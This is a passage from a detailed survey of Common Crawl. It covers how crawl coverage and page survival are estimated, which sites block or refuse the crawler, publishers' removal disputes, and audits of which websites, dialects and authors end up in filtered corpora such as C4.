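This coverage is measured against what that crawler could have reached under its own rules, so it does not contradict Thompson's point that the web as a whole has no measurable size. The estimate also assumes that every address is equally likely to be selected. A crawler that keeps returning to the same pages produces more overlap than a random draw, which makes the estimated coverage too high and the estimated total too low. The paper cites a similar case from the 1990s, when researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap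 between search engines. A later analysis that allowed for unequal chances gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

α also differs from the rate at which pages survive online. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) retested, in October 2023, about a million random addresses that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. Of the pages from 2023, 8% were gone, compared with 22% of those from 2021 and 38% of those from 2013. So 62% of the 2013 addresses still worked after ten years, whereas a survival rate of 73% a year would leave only 4%. The two samples contain different kinds of pages, and an address that still works may lead to different text. But much of the gap probably arises because a page can stay online for years after a crawler can no longer find it, for example when a site removes the last link to it.

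The crawler's choice of pages may also have affected Pew's figures. Of the pages from 2017, 26% had been lost, compared with 32% of those from 2019, even though the 2017 pages were two years older. This would be odd if both years' snapshots had contained the same mix of pages.

Survival also differs greatly between kinds of site, so a single α has to average over short-lived and long-lived pages. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017) studied 18 years of the archived German web and found that 73% of the addresses on shopping sites disappeared within their first year, while pages that had already lasted for years often stayed online.

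### A permanent core of websites

A single survival rate was not enough for Common Crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, by Paris and colleagues, examines 51 snapshots from 2020 to 2025 and counts websites instead of addresses. It uses both the overlap between pairs of snapshots and the number of distinct websites in a run of successive snapshots, which it calls the discovery curve. If the urn model is right, the same c and α determine both.

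To see why, let s(t) be the share of the urn that earlier crawls have already captured when round t begins. The previous round started with s(t−1) and captured a fraction c of the rest, after which a share α of everything survived:

s(t) = α·[s(t−1) + c·(1 − s(t−1))]

The share of websites in round t that no earlier round had captured is 1 − s(t). After many rounds, this share settles at (1 − α)/(1 − α + α·c). For instance, with c = 0.6 and α = 0.9, about 16% of the websites in each crawl would be new.

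The team estimated c and α first from the overlaps and then from the discovery curve, and the results disagreed. The overlaps gave a higher survival rate because they consist mostly of websites that reappear month after month. The discovery curve gave lower values because it depends more on sites that appear only once or twice. No single pair of values reproduced both sets of data.

The remedy is to divide the websites into a core and a shell. Core sites never disappear and every crawl captures them. Shell sites come and go as in the simple urn. If a share κ of a snapshot's websites belongs to the core, all of those turn up again, and the remaining 1 − κ follow the old formula:

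g(t) = κ + (1 − κ)·c·α^t

An illustrative case, with values chosen for easy arithmetic, is κ = 0.4, c = 0.6 and α = 0.9. After one round, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 72% of the websites turn up again. After twelve rounds it is 50%. One can also choose c and α in the simple formula (about 0.75 and 0.967) so that it gives the same two percentages, but it then goes wrong over longer periods:

| Rounds between snapshots | With a core | Single survival rate |
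|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 43% | 34% |
| 48 | 40% | 15% |

With a core, the overlap levels off at 40%, while under a single rate it keeps falling towards zero. In the same example, a shell site lasts nine rounds on average but appears in only 5.4 of them. In the other 3.6 it is online and reachable but the crawler skips it, so a website missing from one snapshot has not necessarily closed. A round does not always last a month. The schedule was irregular in 2021 and 2022, so twelve rounds took between 0.9 and 2.1 years.

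Fitting the model to the overlaps and to the discovery curve of the real snapshots gives a κ near 0.4 in both cases. It is less clear what this is a share of, because the formula for g(t) works if κ is the core's share of a snapshot, but the paper defines κ as the core's share of the urn. Every crawl captures the whole core and only part of the shell, so the core makes up more of a snapshot than of the urn. By the paper's formula for the core's share of a snapshot, a core that makes up 40% of the urn would make up 53% of the snapshot in the example above, and the overlap after twelve rounds would be about 61% rather than 50%. This ambiguity affects the exact figure of 0.4 but not the evidence for a large and stable group of websites.

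The core consists of websites, and the pages captured from them can differ between snapshots. If the crawler takes a random 50 of a site's 1,000 pages each month, the site is in every snapshot, but only about 5% of its pages in one snapshot are also in the next. No one has published a core estimate for single pages in Common Crawl. A fit to individual addresses in the German Academic Web gave a κ of only about 0.06, with α near 0.62 and c near 0.51. That archive comes from a very different crawler, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for Common Crawl, but it suggests that the list of websites can be stable while the pages change a lot.

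The core removes only part of the disagreement, and the two methods still give different values for the coverage of the shell. Paris and colleagues take this as a sign that the shell is itself a mixture of well-connected sites that the crawler captures often and obscure ones that it captures rarely. They propose letting the survival and coverage rates vary with a site's rank, but leave this to later work.

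The faulty exclusion list may also have contributed. The 51 snapshots include the year in which it kept out co.uk, com.br and other suffixes, so those sites disappeared together and later returned together. The urn model assumes that a site never returns once it has gone, so it would count a returning site either as one the crawler had missed or as a new one.

The paper's most useful idea for separating changes in the web from changes in the crawler is that the operator controls c, through budgets and revisit rules, while the web determines α. The paper presents this as a conjecture. Testing it would require changing the crawler's settings while the web stayed the same, or the reverse. Pew's results are also a reason for caution, because a crawler losing track of a page lowers α just as deleting the page does.

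### One segment in place of a whole snapshot

Thompson and Tong advised counting in every snapshot for a year, but that means processing a lot of data. The compressed pages of the September 2023 snapshot alone fill 98 TB. Each snapshot comes in 100 segments of roughly equal size, so if one segment resembled the whole, a researcher could use about 1% of the data instead. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) tested whether one does, using four snapshots from 2019 to 2023.

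He used the index, which is small enough to process in full. For each snapshot, he listed the 100 most common file types and counted them in every segment. He then calculated the rank correlation between each segment and the whole snapshot, which is 1 if the order of frequency is the same in both. The average was about 0.93 in all four snapshots. The best segments reached about 0.96, and the worst ranged from 0.85 to 0.90.

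Nagel's description of the crawler suggests that segments differ for reasons besides chance. To reduce network lookups, the crawler puts multiple addresses from the same host in one segment. It also crawls the segments one after another over 14 days, spending about three hours on each.

Researchers rarely want to study file types, so Thompson also tested whether segments that do well on one property do well on others. The five best segments by file type scored 57.7 out of 100 for language, barely above the average segment's 54.6. Language was a better guide, with the two best segments by language scoring 75.4 for predicting how the pages' dates were distributed over the years. Choosing segments this way seems useful mainly for avoiding a bad one.

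A segment can represent only its own snapshot. In a talk about the paper, Thompson described the test as a first step towards asking whether snapshots represent the web, a question he thought no simple significance test could settle.

### How old the pages are

Thompson's second method uses a single snapshot to study earlier years. Some servers send a Last-Modified date with a page, and about 17% of the pages in the August 2019 snapshot, or hundreds of millions of pages, had a usable one. He added these dates to the index and used them to sort the pages by year.

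He expected web addresses to have grown longer, mainly because of the query, the part after a question mark that passes settings to the server. He tested this on two segments of the September 2023 snapshot, in which about 12 million of 69 million pages carried a date. Addresses had grown only slowly, and more of the growth came from the path, the part that names folders and files, than from the query. Queries looked longer in 2023, apparently because of pages that servers had built at the moment of the crawl.

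Such pages were the main problem with the dates. Among 7.4 million dated pages from the two crawl days, 53% had a Last-Modified time that matched the crawl time to the second, and 70% were within three seconds of it. Others were off by exactly one, two, four or five hours, probably because their servers reported local time without naming the time zone. If 17% of pages have a date and 70% of those dates just record the visit, at most about 5% of a snapshot has a date that could indicate the text's age.

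Thompson interprets the pattern as a sign that the web has moved from human authoring to automatic generation. The figures show how common on-the-fly pages were in one snapshot, but not whether they had become more common or who wrote the text. For example, a blog program may assemble a page in 2023 from a post that someone wrote in 2009.

Another hazard is a spike in 2005, when about 365,000 pages in the 2019 snapshot were dated to the same second, 24 April 2005 at 04:29:37 GMT. They came from more than 31,000 websites, mostly under .ru, .ua and other top-level domains of former Soviet countries. Thompson could not find the cause, but suspected a fault in Common Crawl's data and removed the pages. A default date in web software popular in that region could also explain the spike.

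After this correction, the 2019 and 2023 snapshots gave similar distributions of pages over the years, although they had less than 0.4% of their pages in common. That is reassuring about the choice of segments, but both snapshots are still biased because they can include only pages that were online at the time of the crawl. If sites with short, simple addresses keep their pages online longer, a 2023 snapshot will make the addresses of 2005 look shorter than they were.

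Wikipedia offers a better way to date text because it keeps every past version of its articles, so a researcher can match a copy elsewhere on the web to the version it came from. *Dated Data* (2024) did this for several training corpora and reports that a 2023 snapshot contains many article versions from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama, a corpus that combines filtered Common Crawl text with a direct copy of Wikipedia, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Wikipedia articles are a special case, since other sites copy them freely and seldom update the copies.

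## Sites that block the crawler or have pages removed

Snapshots also lack pages from sites that block the crawler. A site's owner can ban CCBot in robots.txt, or a company that hosts or protects the site can refuse the crawler's requests, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. Either kind of block affects only future snapshots. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* points out that anyone can still download the pages collected earlier. To have those removed, the owner has to ask the foundation, and publishers dispute how much such a request achieves.

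A site owner can block CCBot from a whole site with two lines in robots.txt, one that names the crawler and one that disallows every page. Owners can also block only certain folders, or use an asterisk to address all crawlers. Crawlers can ignore these rules, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies that found CCBot follows them. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files that CCBot reads, so its data show when many sites blocked the crawler.

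### The first large audit

Few sites had such rules before the summer of 2023, when OpenAI announced that owners could use robots.txt to block its crawler, GPTBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked how these rules changed on about 14,000 websites. The study took the 2,000 websites with the most tokens from each of three filtered corpora: C4, made from an April 2019 snapshot, and RefinedWeb and Dolma, which combine many snapshots up to 2023. Removing overlaps left 3,950 websites. The study added 10,000 more, drawn at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora.

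The team collected monthly copies of these sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The copies run from January 2016 to April 2024, with some gaps. The team graded each robots.txt file on a scale from no restriction to a complete ban. Trained annotators labelled the purpose of all the large sites and of 2,000 random ones.

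The main measure is the share of a corpus's tokens from websites that completely ban at least one of a list of crawlers run by AI companies and web archives, including Common Crawl. For the whole corpora, this share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the largest websites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year. News sites had the largest increase. Among the largest websites, bans covered nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites, up from 3% in 2023. Forums and social media also contributed to the rise. Half of the largest websites publish news, compared with 5% of the randomly sampled ones, which helps to explain why bans spread so much faster among the large sites.

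These figures overstate how much Common Crawl lost, because they count sites that banned any of the crawlers, not just CCBot. Among the largest websites in C4, sites that banned OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens and sites that banned CCBot held 13.3%, a little under half of the 28% for any crawler. If the proportion were the same across all of C4, bans on CCBot would cover about 2.4% of its tokens rather than 5%. The text already collected from these sites also stayed in the corpora, so the audit measures how much of the old text a crawler that obeys the bans could no longer collect.

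Longpre and colleagues also found that 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling. Most crawlers don't read these terms, so the restrictions have little effect on what a snapshot contains, though they matter in court.

### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited websites banned CCBot, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who took their list of sites from Google Chrome's usage data. Of the same sites, 10.6% banned GPTBot and 4.0% banned Google's search crawler.

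Most of their breakdowns are for GPTBot only. Of the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% banned it, compared with only 4.0% of shopping sites. Of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% banned it. The rate was 55.4% among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those it rates low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly found that 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites had no rules against AI crawlers.

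Whether a site blocks GPTBot is an imperfect guide to whether it blocks CCBot. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers with licensing deals allow OpenAI's crawlers but ban other AI crawlers. OpenAI can therefore collect articles that developers who depend on Common Crawl cannot.

Most of the biggest news sites block AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's CCBot. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that BuzzStream, a digital PR company, checked almost 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. A similar count in February 2024 found that 61 of 106 sites, or 58%, blocked at least one AI crawler. Only nine of the 50 biggest sites allowed CCBot in 2026.

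The table lists the available figures for CCBot alone. The early 2024 figure comes from a tracker cited in the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*.

| Date | Websites checked | Share that banned CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sites that American voters shared on Twitter | About 3% |
| Early 2024 | The 1,000 most popular | About 20% |
| April 2024 | The largest in C4 | 13.3% of tokens |
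| August/September 2025 | The million most visited | 9.5% |
| January 2026 | The 50 biggest British and American news sites | 82% |

The rows differ more because of the choice of websites than because of the date. Longpre's team forecast that bans would cover another 2% to 4% of the three corpora's tokens by April 2025, but the later audits count websites, not tokens, so they can't be used to test the forecast.

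### Blocks by hosts and delivery networks

Many websites use a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of their pages on servers around the world and sends them to visitors. The company can block a crawler before its request reaches the website's own server. Liu (2025) contrasts this blocking, which a crawler cannot simply ignore, with the voluntary rules in robots.txt.

Cloudflare, one of the largest of these networks, has blocked AI crawlers by default on every new site since 1 July 2025, and it classes CCBot as an AI crawler. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* reports that Cloudflare has also supplied a robots.txt to 3.8 million websites whose owners had never written one. The same article cites a count of about 492,000 websites that name CCBot in robots.txt, about 95% of them to block it. It is not known how many of the owners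 chose to block CCBot themselves.

The people who warn most about accidental blocks stand to benefit from drawing attention to them. The article's author was promoting his own tool for finding them. Burns, who writes that default settings now "silently block" crawlers, and Vaughan, who urges owners to check their settings, both work for the foundation, which wants sites to let its crawler in. Their explanation of how the blocks work is plausible, but they don't estimate how many pages the blocks keep out of the crawl.

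In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) counted the sites that refused the crawler in an earlier snapshot, CC-MAIN-2023-50, from November and December 2023. They left out sites that banned CCBot in robots.txt and looked at the replies the crawler got when a request failed. A program can easily confuse a refusal with an ordinary error page, so they wrote 147 search patterns for phrases that only a refusal would contain, such as a notice that a security service has blocked the visitor.

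About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of those in the snapshot, explicitly refused the crawler, and roughly 80% of them refused every request. A firewall program called ModSecurity issued the refusals at 70% of all the refusing sites. Newfold Digital, a group of hosting companies, hosted 92% of those and blocked the crawler, CCBot, by name. Its rule kept the crawler out of more than half a million sites, and most of their owners had probably never heard of Common Crawl.

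The true number of refusals must have been higher, because the patterns miss any server that refuses without an explicit refusal message. The snapshot also predates Cloudflare's default by a year and a half. However, the 1.68% of sites found to refuse may account for a smaller share of pages. If they were mostly small, as customers of mass-market hosts tend to be, the crawler would have taken only a few pages from each anyway.

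Blocks by hosts and networks probably change the mix of websites differently from publishers' bans, which remove large, well-known sites, especially news sites. A host's rule affects whichever customers it has, and Cloudflare's default applies to new sites, so a snapshot could also lose recently founded businesses and blogs. Ansar and colleagues did not break down the refusing sites by subject, so the size of the effect from host and network blocks is unknown.

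### Removal requests and The Atlantic's investigation

On 17 September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal request it had received to exclude a publisher's material, saying that many users of its data did not know about these requests. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), by June 2026 the registry included the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Associated Press. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covered more than 900 news websites.

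Seven weeks after the registry appeared, The Atlantic published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who accused the foundation of misleading publishers about paywalls and removals. Reisner reported that the archive contained subscription articles, although the foundation said it respected paywalls. He also found that the archive still held articles the foundation had agreed to remove, from The New York Times and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance. Yet the search tool on the foundation's website returned no captures for some publishers that had asked for removal.

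The foundation's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), calling the accusation of lying false and denying that the crawler goes behind paywalls or evades any restriction. That denial is compatible with Reisner's finding, since the crawler cannot detect paywalls that depend on JavaScript.

In his reply, Skrenta acknowledges that the foundation cannot edit its WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the addresses of removed pages out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools and indexes. A successful removal request therefore makes old pages harder to find, but the files that developers download still contain them. Skrenta says the foundation has been open about this, but a publisher that searched for its own site and found nothing could easily have concluded that its pages had been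 deleted.

The dispute has since grown. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to the foundation on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June, Digital Content Next, another American trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the foundation stop collecting articles from the trade body's members and delete those it has. Tobitt reports that the letter alleges the foundation sometimes confirmed a removal and later said the technical work was too expensive. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

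Even a complete deletion would not remove pages from copies that developers had already downloaded or built into filtered corpora. Developers could use the registry to drop the listed sites from their own data, but a listing does not require them to.

If the foundation hides a newspaper's captures in the index of an old snapshot, anyone who counts them there will find fewer than the files contain. Counts of the same snapshot made in 2024 and 2026 may therefore differ, and a researcher could mistake a change in the index for a loss of news pages.

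### How many pages are missing

The BBC is the clearest example of a site that blocks the crawler. The July 2026 snapshot has 2.14 billion captures, and three of its records come from bbc.com, according to Search Engine Journal. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, read the ban in the site's robots.txt and stopped crawling. When a site has a complete and lasting ban, it is safe to infer that its pages are missing from the snapshots.

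Blocks by individual sites don't necessarily make a whole kind of writing rarer in a snapshot, because the crawler can use the requests it saves to fetch pages elsewhere. Suppose that news makes up 10% of captures and that half of those come from publishers that then ban CCBot. News would fall to 5% if pages of other kinds replaced the lost ones, but it would stay at 10% if the crawler fetched more pages from the remaining news sites. The news would then come from a different and, judging by the ratings above, less reliable set of publishers. News agencies' reports can also still be captured from the sites of newspapers that reprint them.

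Bouchaud and Ramaciotti come closest to measuring the loss. They used FineWeb, a filtered English corpus that Hugging Face builds one snapshot at a time, and compared its first release from 2020 with one from 2025. The share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Each release has more than 170 billion tokens, so the later one still contains at least 440 million tokens from such outlets.

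The fall fits the pattern of bans, but the two authors claim no causal link. Hardly any sites banned CCBot before 2023, so about half of the period passed before the bans could have had much effect. The crawler's choice of pages may also have changed in those years. The paper also reports a growing share of text from hyperpartisan websites, but its figures for the relative increase range from 12% in one passage to 55% in another, so the size of that shift is unclear.

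Old copies of pages remain in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, after sites block the crawler. In a sample from popular websites, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had since closed those pages to CCBot. A developer who trains on all years of FineWeb-Edu still gets this text, but nothing the sites have published since they closed, so the news in the corpus grows older on average even if the amount of news stays the same. The bans did not visibly lower the average quality score. The classifier rated 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens from before 2022 as educational, and 9.7% of later ones.

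Bans may also help explain Visokay and colleagues' finding that the best-connected websites have a shrinking share. One could test this by pairing news outlets that banned CCBot in late 2023 with similar outlets that did not, and comparing their captures before and after the bans. The archived robots.txt files give the dates of the bans. The captures would have to come from the WARC files, because many of the publishers that banned the crawler have also asked the foundation to remove their old pages, and the index may no longer list them.

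## Which websites and whose writing fill the filtered corpora

Developers never receive pages from sites that block the crawler, and their filters discard most of the pages they do receive. The remaining documents often keep their web addresses, so auditors can trace the text to its sources. Much of this auditing concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 snapshot to train a language model called T5. According to Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), C4 became one of the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl because most developers reuse such a corpus rather than make their own.

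C4's audits are now out of date, because the corpus predates ChatGPT and nearly all bans on CCBot. The New York Times, one of its largest sources, has since blocked the crawler. But C4's sources have been examined in more ways than those of any other filtered corpus.

Google described C4 but didn't release it, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it for *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* and published three versions.

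| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4 contains a third of the English pages but only 11% of their tokens. Much of the token loss probably comes from the punctuation rule, which shortens the pages C4 keeps.

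### The largest websites in C4

The largest website in C4 by tokens is patents.google.com, Google's collection of patents, followed by Wikipedia. The top 25 also include The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Guardian, the scientific publishers PLOS and Frontiers, and the investment-advice site Fool.com. Few of them were among the 25 most visited websites at the time. In raw snapshots, by contrast, the blog host blogspot.com has the most captures.

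*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, though less than 0.05% of the total. Google's patent site supplied the most tokens, but only because patents are so long. Its roughly 90,700 patents make up 0.025% of C4's documents.

Some of this patent text is machine-generated. Google automatically translates foreign patents into English, and 10.6% of the patents in C4 come from offices that require another language, such as those in Japan, China and South Korea. Dodge and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some applicants also file their own translations. However, another 7% come from the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which accept several languages, so the true share could be higher. Many older patents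 are scans that software converted to text, misreading some letters, and some of these were also machine-translated. Translated patents are a tiny part of C4, but they show that training data contained machine-written text years before chatbots became popular.

### What the websites are about

The Washington Post (2023) sorted C4's websites by subject in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*. Its reporters merged mobile and language versions of the same site, which left 15.1 million websites. The analytics company Similarweb had categories for about 10 million of them. Most of the others had gone offline in the four years since the crawl, so the results overrepresent sites that stayed online.

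Business and industry was the largest category, with 16% of the classified tokens, followed by technology with 15% and then news and media. Community sites, mostly religious, had about 5%. Of the 20 largest religious sites, 14 were Christian, two Jewish and one Muslim. More than half a million personal blogs made up 3.8%.

Five of the top ten sites were news outlets, although news as a category ranked only third. The list of large sites also includes unlikely choices for a training set, such as two private copies of state voter registers in the top 100, and at least ten websites that sell dumpsters.

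### The long tail

The reporters first planned to classify only the 1,000 largest websites, by hand. They dropped this plan when they learned that those sites held just 8% of the tokens, as two of them recount in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*.

Elazar and colleagues counted the tokens from every host in several corpora, including C4 and the English parts of two multilingual corpora, OSCAR and mC4. All three come from Common Crawl.

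| Corpus | Hosts | Tokens from the median host | 75th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.7 million | 964 | 3,886 | 137,117 |
| OSCAR | 15.4 million | 1,351 | 6,108 | 440,577 |
| mC4 | 62.2 million | 1,448 | 5,984 | 477,951 |

The average host in C4 has about 9,800 tokens, ten times the median. No host in the smaller half has more than 964 tokens, so that half holds at most 3% of the text. By the same reasoning, the smallest three quarters hold at most 13%. The top 1,000 sites hold another 8%, so at least 79% of C4 must come from the roughly 3.9 million hosts in between. The smallest of these contributed about nine pages of average length.

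These figures don't show how the 79% is divided between big and modest sites. A log-normal curve fits the percentiles fairly well and would give the largest 1% of hosts, about 157,000, a little over 40% of all tokens. That is probably somewhat low, because the same curve gives the top 1,000 only about 4%. As a rough estimate, half of C4's tokens come from 157,000 hosts and the rest from more than 15 million.

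The software developer Simon Willison looked up his blog in the Washington Post's search tool and found that it ranks 106,649th in C4 (Willison, 2023). That puts it in the top 1% of sites, yet its 189,767 tokens make up only 0.0001% of the corpus. One site of this size has little effect on a model, but a filter that removes a whole class of such sites can have a large effect.

Other corpora are more concentrated. Google.com accounts for over 5% of the English documents in mC4, compared with 0.07% of captures in the raw snapshot of December 2025. Elazar and colleagues don't explain the high figure. In RedPajama, arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of the tokens that can be traced to a URL, but its builders deliberately added scientific papers.

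The audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover more specialised collections. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites in which 37 hosts supply half of the tokens from HTML pages. One host supplies 9.3% of the tokens but 0.09% of the documents. PDFs are spread more evenly, with 162 hosts supplying half of their tokens. The collection is much narrower than a Common Crawl snapshot, so its contrast with C4 doesn't show that web corpora have become more concentrated since 2019.

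For small languages, most documents often come from only a few kinds of website. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus with 1,868 language-script pairs. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from Wikipedia and its sister projects or from Bible-related websites, mainly the latter. Speakers of these languages may have few other websites, but the bias of some language identifiers towards religious text may also contribute.

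### What an address can and cannot tell

Counting web addresses is a good way to find out where text came from and how much of it depends on a few sources. Developers can also use the counts, for instance, to limit how much text they take from the largest hosts.

The source of a text can affect what a model learns about a subject. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in The New York Times (74.0% and 69.5%) and absent in Al Jazeera, where both figures were close to 43%. The counts for each news site cover at most a few thousand words, and they don't establish what caused the gap in C4 as a whole.

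A website's address is a poor guide to the kind of writing on it. The Post's classification puts sites.google.com under technology, although it hosts pages for a judo club in Reading and a Catholic preschool in New Jersey. It also puts Medium, which hosts tens of thousands of blogs, under technology. A newspaper publishes news reports, opinion columns and recipes under one address.

A page's address also doesn't show whether the same text appears elsewhere. The most common duplicate in OSCAR is a forum notice telling visitors that they must register to log in, which occurs 1.79 million times. Some text in C4 also appears in tests that researchers use to compare models. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for 5,463 sentences from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, and found 54% of them word for word. They did not find the test's answers alongside the sentences, so a model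 could have seen the sentences in training but not the answers.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that harmonic centrality, a measure of how well linked a website is, was almost useless for predicting scores from DCLM, a widely used quality classifier. Across about 27,900 hosts, the rank correlation was between −0.16 and 0.05, depending on the type of top-level domain. This is limited evidence about text quality, because DCLM's median score was 0.289 for non-English hosts and 0.001 for English ones.

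When a corpus doesn't include web addresses, researchers can study its vocabulary instead. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) does this for eleven Chinese corpora and also tracks vocabulary across Chinese Common Crawl snapshots. Among terms related to online video, the ten most frequent changed little from year to year (a Jaccard similarity of 0.76), but the full list changed a lot (0.31). A count of websites would not show this turnover if the same sites had changed their wording.

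### Countries and dates

Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's text comes from by looking up the server locations of 175,000 random pages. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, or about 1.7% of the total. Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.05% or less. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) misquotes the Indian figure as 3.4% of the whole corpus.

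Server locations probably exaggerate the American share, because a company in Mumbai or Lagos may rent space in a Virginia data centre. Authors' descriptions of themselves are better evidence. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that India comes third, after the United States and the United Kingdom, in a collection of English-language websites that state a location.

Audits of image captions measure geography by the places the captions refer to. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examines DataComp1B, a set of images and captions from Common Crawl, and finds that the United States accounts for 13.55% of the captions that could be assigned to a country, more than any other country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) finds that English captions overrepresent the United States, Britain and Canada and underrepresent Africa and South America, while Japan leads in Japanese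 captions. Part of the geographic skew therefore comes from the choice of language. These percentages aren't directly comparable with C4's 51.3%, which is based on server location, because a server in one country may hold photographs of another.

The dates of documents in C4 are estimates too. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50,000 addresses and looked up the earliest Internet Archive record of each. By this measure, 92% of the documents date from 2011 to 2019, and most of the rest date from the ten years before that. The Archive had only about 60% of the addresses, and its first record of a page is sometimes many months later than publication, which makes the estimate too late. The estimate can also be too early, if someone rewrote an old page shortly before the crawl.

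### Whose pages the word blocklist removed

C4's last filter drops any page that contains a word from a public list of 402 English terms and one emoji. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 8% of the documents (30 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, presumably because a long text has more chances to include a listed word.

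Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care. Pages that mention sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

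The list also affected some varieties of English very differently from others. The team used a model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data to assign each document to its most likely dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
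| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The blocklist is not the main reason why C4 has so little African American English, despite the large difference in removal rates. Calculating backwards from these figures gives a share of only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Perhaps the crawler and the earlier filters had already missed or removed most of it, or people seldom write web pages in the dialect they use on Twitter. A model trained on tweets may also fail to recognise the dialect in longer and more formal texts.

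### Whose pages the quality and language filters remove

Lucy and colleagues studied website authors using what they wrote about themselves on "about" pages, rather than guessing from their wording as dialect labels do. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites with such a page from 24 snapshots between 2020 and 2023, and paired each "about" page with one other random page from the same site. They then used programs to extract the website's topic, its country, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and any occupations that a person named. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Country labels were available for 63% of the sites and were right 91% of the time in a hand-checked sample.

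The team ran ten filters from well-known corpora on the random pages. Five score a text by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia, four identify English, and one is a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols. To compare the scoring filters, they considered two cutoffs, one that keeps only the top 10% of pages and one that removes only the bottom 10%. If scores were unrelated to occupation, the first cutoff would keep about 10% of each occupational group's pages and the second would remove about 10%.

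| What the filter treats as good text | Group it keeps most often | Group it removes most often |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |

These filters seem to select largely by subject. The ones trained on links from Reddit or Wikipedia strongly favour news sites, and most of them penalise pages about homes, property or cleaning services. In a regression that included topic, continent, page length and type of owner, many topics had a larger effect on quality scores than the other factors. Pages connected with less prestigious occupations also scored lower, but that relationship was small.

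Organisations' pages did worse than individuals', although the researchers had expected them to do better because organisations can afford editors. The rule-based filter, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are product listings. The rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. The fashion pages may have made sense to visitors, who could see the pictures.

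Each test used only one filter, but developers combine several, so the removal rates don't describe any finished corpus. The sample also excludes websites without an "about" page, as well as pages that an initial language check had rejected.

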